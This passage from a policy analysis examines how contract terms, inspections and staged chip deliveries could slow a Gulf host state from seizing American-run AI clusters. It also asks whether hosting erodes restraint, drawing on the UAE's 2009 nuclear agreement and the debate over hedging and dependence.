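The same idea applies to the host's own chips under the rule that G42 and Core42 must become American companies, or win renewed approval, by 6 April 2027. The rule's effect would depend on what "American" means. EnterpriseAM mentions a middle option that would put the most sensitive parts of G42 under American control, with a separate board. If that board controlled the administrator accounts, the UAE would lose much of the computing power it can now use without a confrontation. If G42 only registered in an American state and kept the same staff, a breakout would take just as long.

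**Access and settings.** Terms about access would do more than terms about ownership, and they would not require new chips or an act of Congress. A contract could forbid the host's side from holding any administrator account and require the operator to keep the credentials and network settings outside the country. It could also require staff to erase the settings of every switch and server within hours when they leave, and to rehearse doing so. If these terms pushed the first two stages to their high estimates of six and four months, the quickest breakout would take about a year instead of 14 weeks, roughly the breakout time American negotiators sought from Iran in 2015.

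Terms that rely on staff to carry out an erasure procedure are weaker in wartime, because staff sheltering from missiles may not carry it out, and a host that moved first could keep them from using their computers. An operator could reduce this risk by running the cluster from abroad and leaving only technicians on site. The host would also object that a system built for quick erasure could fail by accident and stop services its ministries depend on.

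**A cap on the host's share** of the chips limits what the host can do lawfully. With 20,000 of the 100,000 chips, the 66-day run would take 330 days. A cap would not constrain a host that had decided to seize the cluster, and it makes seizure more tempting because four-fifths of the chips belong to someone else. A cap is therefore most useful against gradual redirection, and only if someone checks that the host stays within it.

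**Inference-only sites.** The physical design of an inference-only site would slow training by limiting the bandwidth between cabinets. Suppose each cabinet holds one copy of a trillion-parameter model. After every training step, it has to send about 4 terabytes, twice the size of the corrections to the model, because the cabinets first add up their partial results and then share the totals. This takes about half a second if each of the cabinet's 72 chips can send 800 gigabits a second. An inference site might give the whole cabinet one terabit a second, and the exchange would then take 32 seconds. If the computing takes ten seconds, each step would last about four times as long, and the 66-day run would stretch to about 260 days.

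Engineers could recover some of that loss by sending corrections while the chips compute, or by sending them less often. They could also install faster links, but a training network for this cluster needs about 100,000 fast connections and the switches to join them, which a host would struggle to buy quietly. Slow links would not stop a host that only wanted to run an open-weight model at scale in an emergency, since each cabinet can run the model on its own. They would also mean the operator could no longer use the site for its own large training runs.

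**Delivery in stages.** If the chips arrived in four equal stages, a host that acted after the first would have 25,000 chips and need 264 days for the run. Each later stage could depend on a clean inspection. Humain's October order works somewhat like this, since most of it still awaits final agreements. In the UAE, by contrast, the July rule removed G42's ceiling of 35,000 GB300s, so the pace now depends on how fast Nvidia can deliver and G42 can build.

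**On-site inspection.** Inspectors can help detect a breakout sooner, but they can't slow it down. Early detection matters most for secret redirection, in which the operator obeys a government order and keeps quiet. The main run and the further training would take at least ten weeks, so inspectors who saw the job records at least once a month would find out about six weeks before the training finished.

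Rehman, who is not a lawyer, criticises the Chip Security Act because its audits are "periodic" and need not be random, which would let a site move incriminating equipment before a visit. A host could pause a hidden training run for the day, so inspectors would need to arrive without notice or read the electricity meters and job records continuously. A host could also expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in December 2002. That gave other countries early warning, but North Korea still tested a bomb less than four years later, so the value of early warning depends on the response.

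An **automatic cut-off** clause would stop deliveries, repairs and updates as soon as the host broke its terms. It is meant to deter the host from breaking them. A host might hope that Washington would hesitate to punish an ally in the middle of a war, and an automatic rule removes some of that hope. The clause would barely affect a run already under way. After nine months without spare parts, about 96 per cent of the chips would still work.

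An automatic supply cutoff would leave Washington no discretion if a false alarm or minor breach triggered it, and a host that had already lost its supplies would have less reason to leave the clusters alone. A graduated clause would be safer, since it could suspend the next delivery after a minor breach and end all supply only after a seizure.

The UAE already faces a kind of automatic cut-off, but it is badly designed. The approval for G42 and Core42 is due to expire in April 2027 whether or not they have kept their promises, so it doesn't tie supply to the host's restraint in using the clusters. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to hold on to its status than to restructure G42, and that the vagueness would last as long as Washington saw commercial interest and no evidence of risk. If she is right, the deadline will probably pass without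 a rupture, but the UAE will have learned little from it about which behaviour Washington rewards.

### Landlords without rights

The strictest terms combined would make the host a landlord with fewer rights than an ordinary one. It would pay for the building and the power station, but it would not own the chips, log in to them or know what ran on them, and foreign inspectors could enter without notice. EnterpriseAM reports that global technology companies came to the Gulf for its cheap energy and available land, but the two governments want more than rent. They describe their projects as national AI industries, and G42 sells its services abroad as an alternative to dependence on either superpower. EnterpriseAM writes that Emirati leaders must choose between keeping control of G42 and keeping its access to chips, and that giving up the company's Emirati identity would seriously damage the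 country's standing.

The hosts also carry much of the physical risk. EnterpriseAM reports that six months after Iran attacked Amazon's sites, the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones. A government whose hospitals or banks ran on such a site would reasonably want a say in what the operator did during an attack.

Chiara Spina, of the business school Insead, told The National that the UAE's advantage would lie in data centres that had proved extremely safe. If so, the country has a commercial reason to accept some of these terms, since customers who worry about where American chips end up might pay more for a site with inspectors. This reasoning supports audits and customer checks much more than terms that lock the host out of the machines in its own building, because those terms protect the operator from the host and offer other customers little.

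A better exchange would give the host a defined right to computing in an emergency. The contract could promise the government a tenth of the first 200 MW during an armed attack, with the American operator still running the machines. That is about 140 cabinets, each with enough memory for several copies of a 3-trillion-parameter model. The most likely reason for a sudden takeover is a wartime need to run many copies of an existing model, so this clause would remove much of the motive. In return, the host could accept that only the operator has access to the rest.

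Terms that offered the host nothing could make a breakout faster. A government that could never use the hosted chips would have more reason to buy and run its own, as Humain does, and it would then have no foreign operator to displace. President Trump's threat in November 2026 to tax American companies that build data centres abroad could have the same effect. The National expects the threat to speed up domestic development in both countries. Fewer American-run clusters would leave a host less to seize, but if the UAE replaced even a third of the first 200 MW with its own chips, it could start a training run the size of Grok 4's without seizing anything, and finish the main training in a little over six months.

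## Whether hosting erodes restraint

Contracts and export rules can slow a breakout, but hosting might also make a government more inclined to attempt one. The worry comes down to a short argument:

1. A state that hosts other countries' clusters and builds no frontier model of its own is showing restraint.
2. Hosting gives that state a latent frontier capability.
3. A latent capability makes it cheaper or more tempting to abandon restraint.
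4. So hosting erodes the restraint it appears to show.

Restraint means choosing not to pursue a capability that one could pursue. A state that cannot build a frontier model, or that other states stop from building one, is not showing restraint, even if it looks cautious. The argument that hosting erodes restraint therefore requires evidence that the UAE or Saudi Arabia has chosen to hold back on AI. The UAE chose to hold back on nuclear technology in 2009, so that decision is a useful standard for judging its position on AI.

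### What the UAE gave up in 2009

In May 2009 the UAE and the United States signed a civil nuclear energy agreement. Article 7 bars the UAE from having an enrichment or reprocessing plant on its territory and from any activity related to either process. President Obama told Congress that no American partner had accepted such an obligation before (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009).

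The UAE had announced the policy in a white paper the year before. In January 2009 the two governments signed a first version of the agreement without an explicit ban, then reopened the text mainly to add one. The renunciation was therefore "not merely a pledge", according to the U.S. *Senate Hearing 111-331*.

If the UAE breaks the ban, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of whatever it supplied, paying fair market value. The agreement runs for 30 years, but the ban continues after that while American-supplied material or equipment remains in the country. Before Washington would license any exports, the UAE also had to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider powers. In return, the United States promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of reactor fuel.

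Critics objected that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Article 7 does cover any enrichment plant on Emirati soil, whoever supplies it. But Washington can demand the return of only what came from the United States.

The UAE gave up little by making the promise, because it had no reactor at the time and could buy fuel abroad. The promise is also partly conditional. If Washington gives better terms to another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons, the UAE can ask for talks on changing its agreement to match.

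That clause may soon matter, because Saudi Arabia refused for more than ten years to give up enrichment and has now obtained an agreement that doesn't require it to. The agreement went to Congress in August 2026. It allows enrichment on Saudi soil if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study (Arms Control Association, 2026). Enrichment would be limited to 5 per cent uranium-235, or 20 per cent after a further study. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, finds that only two of 26 American nuclear agreements, those with the UAE and Taiwan, include both the renunciation and the wider inspections. She thinks the Saudi terms could lead other partners to ask for the same.

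### No such promise on AI

Neither Gulf state has published a comparable commitment on frontier AI. The table compares the nuclear agreement with what is publicly known about the UAE's AI arrangements.

| | Nuclear agreement of 2009 | AI arrangements at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the UAE gives up | Enrichment and reprocessing | Some Chinese technology and investments; no known limit on training |
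| Form | Binding agreement between governments | Company pledges, licence conditions and public statements |
| What it receives | Access to reactors and fuel | Access to chips |
| Checks | IAEA inspections | Security and reporting conditions, mainly on older shipments |
| American response to a breach | Demand the goods back and end cooperation | Stop deliveries |
| Duration | 30 years, longer for the ban if American material remains | April 2027 for G42, no end date for ministries |

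The existing promises are mostly about China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) report in the Foreign Policy article *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that G42 sold its stakes in some Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment under its deal with Microsoft. Humain has also pledged to divest from China, according to the American Security Project. Washington can judge from these steps who else might get access to the chips, but the steps don't limit what the UAE or Saudi Arabia may train.

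Al Otaiba (2026), in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, claimed that the UAE protects advanced technology to a "gold standard", with active oversight by both governments. American officials use the same phrase for nuclear agreements like the one of 2009, where it refers to giving up a technology rather than guarding one. The UAE Embassy presented the absence of sensitive nuclear technology as the main attraction of the country's policy in 2009, but in 2026 it was celebrating the arrival of the chips.

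Export licences are confidential, so either government may have made a private promise. Such a promise would be weaker than Article 7 because other countries couldn't hold the government to it.

The two states' stated ambitions also don't suggest restraint. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a Middle East Institute report, Soliman (2026) writes that the Gulf states want to develop advanced technology as well as buy it and invest in it. Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon models and Humain's planned site with xAI suggest the same ambition. An Emirati writer in the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips. The UAE intends to run the region’s AI* describes a somewhat different aim of producing computing power and renting it to the whole region. He calls this his country's most ambitious bet and the one most likely to fail. The UAE wouldn't need its own frontier model to do this, but he was not writing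 for the government.

The Emirati position is still arguably one of restraint. The UAE has money, several groups that can train a model from scratch and, since July 2026, permission to buy as many American chips as it can get. It could put all of this into one national frontier project, but instead it lets OpenAI run the country's largest cluster. If its leaders believe that AI will soon match human ability in every field, as Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly does, leaving the best machines to foreigners is a sacrifice.

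However, the UAE has been able to choose whether to train a frontier model only for a few months. The Biden administration stopped most exports of advanced chips to the Gulf in late 2023, which prevented a frontier project for the next year and a half. Since then the chips have only started to arrive, and the clouds that G42 and Humain run themselves are far too small for a frontier run. The Emirati and Saudi governments are also paying for larger models each year, so they appear to be trying to catch up. No treaty requires any state to forgo frontier training, so neither government could be following such a rule.

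A narrower version of the first premise is more plausible. A host that leaves the operator in charge of a working American-run cluster is showing restraint, because it could try to take command. That restraint can't exist before the cluster does, so hosting creates it. The important question is whether it lasts.

### Hedging and dependence

People who agree on how many chips are in the Gulf can still disagree about how hosting them affects a state's restraint. In the hedging view, each delivery brings the host closer to a national frontier model, which is part of why the host values it. Others argue that each delivery makes the host more dependent on the supplier, so a takeover becomes less attractive.

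The argument that host states are hedging starts from the amount of compute involved. In May 2025 Phillips-Robins described the chips reportedly on offer as "something larger than any AI training system" then in existence, in TIME's *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports*. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* warns that countries could quickly start military programmes with chips meant for civilian work. The Cairo Review's *Great Power Competition Makes Its Exit as Middle Eastern AI Ambitions Grow* doesn't expect a sharp break, but it does expect the Gulf states to move faster towards technological autonomy and to try to shorten their existing arrangements with American companies.

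The reported plan for Saudi enrichment is the closest nuclear parallel to a hosted cluster. The United States might build and run a "black box" plant in the kingdom that Saudi staff could not enter. The Arms Control Association warns that the kingdom could try to seize or nationalise the plant if relations broke down, and that knowledge of the technology could leak long before that. Washington has never supplied an enrichment plant to a state without nuclear weapons, even on these terms, so there is no record of whether the arrangement works. Knowledge would leak from a cluster too, because local technicians who repair the machines for three years learn how the site works and stay when the operator leaves.

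Those who argue that hosting makes the Gulf states dependent on the United States point out how much of the Gulf's AI is American. G42's campus will use Nvidia chips and Oracle's cloud, and a regional version of ChatGPT is to run across the Emirati government, according to the Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration*. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes the deals as a way to tie the Gulf states to American technology. Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, argues that a country missing any one of chips, capital, energy, expertise or connections cannot seriously compete. A host that seized a cluster would keep the energy and the capital but lose its source of new chips and much of the expertise.

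The prospect of further deliveries restrains the host, but each delivery reduces what is still to come and adds to what the host could seize, so the temptation to take over the cluster grows as the site fills up. Suppose that a 1 GW cluster arrives in five equal stages and the host may use a fifth of it. After the first stage, a host that took everything would gain the Americans' 160 MW and give up its fifth of the 800 MW still to come, which is also 160 MW. After the third stage, it would gain 480 MW and give up 80 MW. After the last, it would gain 800 MW and lose only replacement chips.

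This calculation leaves out the investments and air defences that a host would also risk, which for now outweigh any number of megawatts. It also treats the replacements as worth little, although a host that thinks ten years ahead would value them highly. But it does show that dependence is strongest while a large order is outstanding, and doesn't simply grow with each chip. The UAE has such an order outstanding at the end of 2026.

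A host that seizes the machines can't capture the American models along with them. A ministry that runs its services on ChatGPT would probably lose access to it on the day of a takeover and have to switch to an open-weight model in the middle of a crisis. If the host's government uses American models for more of its work each year, a takeover becomes more disruptive for it, even after the last chip has arrived. A takeover would be much less disruptive for a host that runs its ministries on its own models.

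Both readings can be true of the same country. A government can depend on its supplier this year and also value the machines as insurance in case the supplier lets it down. The Alexander Hamilton Society argues that the current deals encourage this because each Gulf state has a separate agreement with Washington and no assurance that it will last, so it is rational to keep other options open. The society proposes replacing the separate deals with a group of states guaranteed priority access to American technology.

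### What "We are not hedging" can prove

"We are not hedging", Al Otaiba said in the same speech of 8 May 2026. He added that the UAE was not diversifying away from American technology and was doubling down on its choice.

"Hedging" has at least three meanings in this debate. To the ambassador it meant splitting purchases between the United States and China, as War on the Rocks says Gulf partners do. Soliman calls AI a hedge against falling oil income. In nuclear strategy it means deliberately keeping the time needed to build a bomb short. The ambassador's denial applies only to the first meaning. A government could buy every chip from Nvidia, and so keep the ambassador's word, while making sure it could run them on its own. Buying only American chips might even be the best way to do this, since they are the best for training.

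A denial is also weak evidence because a government that is secretly hedging can easily issue one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of governments with no thought of breaking out would issue a denial, and that 90 per cent of secret hedgers would too. An observer who had thought both kinds equally likely should then raise the chance that the government is sincere from 50 per cent to only 51. If 80 per cent of sincere governments but only 20 per cent of hedgers would give up all their administrator accounts, seeing a government do so should raise the chance from 50 per cent to 80. Giving up the accounts is stronger evidence because it is harder for a hedger to imitate.

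The statement deserves a little more weight than this suggests, because the ambassador made it in public to an American audience, and the UAE would look foolish if it then ordered a large number of Huawei chips. Some of the UAE's actions also support the statement. It has invested heavily in the United States, and in January 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI, critical minerals and supply chains.

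Al Otaiba also cited the UAE's departure from the oil producers' group OPEC after nearly 60 years, offering it as proof that the country had committed itself to a new era. An American planner could just as reasonably take it as evidence that the UAE will leave a long-standing arrangement once its interests change.

Essaid (2026), in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, reports the same words beside an account of Abu Dhabi's push for "sovereign" AI infrastructure. The two may be compatible, since American companies sell "sovereign" AI products. But a country that wants both to control its own systems and to rely on one foreign supplier will eventually have to decide which matters more.

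### Gaining from the capability without using it

A host could profit from latent compute even if it never took over the cluster, because the result of a negotiation depends partly on what each side would have if the talks failed. Suppose a cluster produces $10 billion a year for the host and the operator together. If neither could earn anything without the other, an even split would give them $5 billion each. If the host could earn $2 billion by running the machines alone, the two sides would be bargaining over the other $8 billion, and an even split of that would bring the host's total to $6 billion a year, $1 billion more than before.

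This works only if the threat is believable. If running the machines alone would bring sanctions that cost the host $3 billion a year, it would do better to leave them off and would be back to $5 billion. The expected penalties for a seizure are much larger than that, so the threat currently adds little to the host's bargaining position. The host can still threaten to raise electricity prices or delay permits, but any host can do this, whether or not it has the skill to run a cluster.

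The host might ask for more chips as well as more money. It could argue that it would need the Americans' machines less if Washington let it buy more of its own. The UAE's investments and military ties to Washington explain the very generous terms it got in July 2026 much better than latent compute does, since it had almost none to bargain with at the time.

Security is probably what a Gulf host wants most. CSIS suggests that compute could make the region more important in American foreign policy, as oil did. But Soliman argues that the United States can benefit from Gulf computing without having to defend it, because operators can copy data and move work to other sites. His report came out in February 2026, the month the war with Iran began, and Amazon's slow recovery from the attacks suggests that moving the work is harder than he expected. A host could reasonably say that American clusters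 need American air defences. But that argument rests on the presence of the operator's property and staff, and would be just as strong if the host did not know how to run the machines.

The nuclear case is a better example of a state benefiting from an option it has not used. Saudi leaders have said since 2018 that they would match an Iranian bomb, and the kingdom repeatedly refused to renounce enrichment. It got looser terms than the UAE, which renounced enrichment early. The Arms Control Association also asks whether the kingdom, once it can enrich uranium at home, might use the threat of a bomb to obtain security guarantees. Other governments may conclude that they would benefit from holding out.

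By holding out, however, Saudi Arabia went a decade without the power reactors it was negotiating for. It still has none, while the UAE has working ones. Chips lose their value much faster than reactors, and a host that refused reasonable terms on AI for ten years would miss several generations of hardware.

### Whether temptation becomes erosion

Hosting could make a takeover more tempting without eroding restraint, because other considerations might always outweigh the temptation. Restraint erodes only if hosts become more likely to act, and the nuclear evidence on that is mixed. The argument that hosting erodes restraint would be most convincing for a host that had already lost its supply of chips.

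The UAE's reactors are a weak counter-example because the country never acquired nuclear latency. Its restraint seems to have survived building a large nuclear industry, but we can infer little from that about restraint in a country that does acquire latency.

In 2009 the UAE gave up a technology it didn't have when it wanted something only a few suppliers could sell, and Washington used that leverage to reopen a signed agreement. With AI, the two governments have agreed to deliver the chips first, and there is no sign that Washington asked for a limit on training. Every stage of construction makes such a limit more expensive for the host, because it would restrict machines and teams that the country has already paid for. The most convincing argument that hosting erodes restraint is therefore that it can make a host less willing to promise restraint, though it may do little to weaken a promise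 already made.

A host with a large order outstanding still has a strong reason to listen to its supplier. G42's approval expires in April 2027, and Washington could offer to extend it in return for a limit on training. Such a deal would be easier to reach before the first gigawatt is complete.

### The case against offshoring and the case for partnership

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed such a limit in May 2025, a week before the two governments unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. They wanted American companies to keep their largest operations at home and build only some data centres in the Gulf, together with local firms such as G42. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

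Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue partly on economic grounds. American developers were already short of chips, so every chip sold to a Gulf company was one that they could not buy. If Washington let some American companies use cheap Gulf energy, their competitors would have to follow. If the United States did run short of power, they add, Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway had plenty and were more reliable allies. They also compare the plan with America's long dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and fear that the United States would again have to please governments whose interests differ from its own. They note that China is the UAE's largest trading partner outside oil and that the two countries' air forces have trained together in Xinjiang.

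The Middle East Institute has published the opposite case, mainly in Soliman's work. According to its summary of his Foreign Policy article, China would soon take America's place if Washington turned away partners who clearly preferred American technology. In his report *From Crude to Compute*, he argues that the United States needs the Gulf's energy and capital as much as the Gulf needs American chips and talent. He thinks the six Gulf monarchies could account for 5 to 10 per cent of new AI chips worldwide over the next decade, and he recommends a formal agreement between them and Washington. The report acknowledges support from the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm, and Soliman also works for a consultancy that advises on technology and energy. His sponsors' industry would benefit from the policy, though that doesn't make him wrong.

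Both sides start from the fact that China could not yet export advanced chips in large numbers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conclude that Washington could drive a hard bargain. Soliman concludes that it should hurry to "lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem" before China catches up. The shortage weakens his warning about a vacuum, at least in the short term, because China can't fill one without chips to spare. His warning is stronger over five or ten years, when a Gulf state that remembered an American refusal might have another supplier.

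The bigger difference for restraint is that only one side wants a limit. Soliman hopes the Gulf will develop its own talent and laboratories, and he treats its reliance on American technology as enough of a safeguard. The limit was also practical. The November 2025 approvals allowed each company 35,000 GB300s, enough to match Grok 4 but far too few for the assumed 2026 frontier, so they would have kept each company roughly a generation behind. This came close to the proposal, perhaps by accident, until the July 2026 rule removed the ceiling for the UAE.

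The chip limit on G42 in Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's plan would still not have covered the chips in a nearby American-run cluster, though the plan accepted such clusters only on a modest scale. Soliman's safeguard weakens whenever Washington stops deliveries. Combining the two would cover more cases than either alone. The host could have a large American-run cluster, and so a strong interest in continued supply, while agreeing to a limit on what it trains for itself.

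### Two states with the same chips

Suppose two states each have 100,000 GB300s on their territory. One owns and runs them, while the other hosts them for an American operator. A group of countries invites both states to join an agreement not to train frontier models. The group might offer chips in return, as in the "chips-for-peace" arrangement that Tim Fist, a policy researcher, suggested to Transformer.

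The host would first have to decide whether its promise covered all frontier training on its territory or only its own models. Article 7 of the nuclear agreement applies to everything on Emirati territory. A similar rule for AI would also forbid the American operator to train frontier models there, and the operator would probably refuse. If the promise covered only the host's own models, the operator could continue frontier training there. The two versions are nearly equivalent for a state that owns and runs its chips. An agreement that counted chips by country would not distinguish such a state from one that only hosts them.

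If the promise of restraint covers only a state's own models, a host is more likely to keep it in normal times than a state that owns its cluster. The owner could start a secret training run during its ordinary work and finish the main part of training a Grok 4-sized model in about ten weeks. A host would first have to get past the operator, which in effect inspects the cluster full-time. The operator would notice at once and have a commercial reason to complain.

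But the host's promise is weaker evidence of what its government wants, because the government would have trouble breaking it anyway. The owner could easily break its own promise, so if it also accepts inspectors or sells some of its chips, other members learn a good deal about its intentions. The host is reliable mainly because of the operator, and the operator may leave. An evacuation during a war would remove the guarantee just when the government had the strongest reason to want the machines, while the owner's position would stay much the same.

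Members could deal with this by making the host's promise last as long as the American chips stay in the country, whoever runs them, as the nuclear agreement does with nuclear material. They could also require inspectors to take over monitoring if the operator left. Demanding the chips back would be less useful than it is for nuclear goods, because a host that had broken its promise would be unlikely to help return them.

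Other members would also want to know whether the host was hedging. Some of its conduct would give an indication.

| Conduct | More likely if the host is hedging | More likely if it is simply dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | Asks for its own, or for a right to step in | Leaves them with the operator |
| Spare parts | Stores many more than its own clouds need | Relies on regular deliveries |
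| Staff | Keeps a large training team with few products to show for it | Trains people to use and adapt American models |
| Sites for inference | Pays extra for links fast enough for training | Buys the cheaper links |
| Inspection | Accepts checks on customers but not on job records | Accepts both |
| Government services | Makes sure they can run on national models | Runs them on American models |

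Public evidence about the UAE points more to dependence. The country lets American companies run its largest cluster and plans to use ChatGPT across the government. Scattering the rest of the campus would also fit this reading, although Iranian missiles are reason enough to do that. But the UAE also pays for several teams that train models from scratch, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that its leaders have encouraged Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to build advanced factories there. Such a factory would be the clearest sign yet that the UAE wants to do without American suppliers, but it would also fit an ordinary plan to diversify the economy. Saudi Arabia runs its own small cloud and has hired a Chinese company to build a model, which looks like hedging between suppliers and is little evidence about whether it would break out.

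The most informative items in the table, the accounts and the spare parts, are not public. Washington could test a host's intentions by offering a guaranteed share of the cluster in emergencies in exchange for operator-only access. The deal would remove the option of a takeover, but a government that mainly wanted computing power during a war would still have good reason to accept. A refusal would not prove that the host wanted that option, because it might simply doubt that an American company would keep the machines running during an attack.
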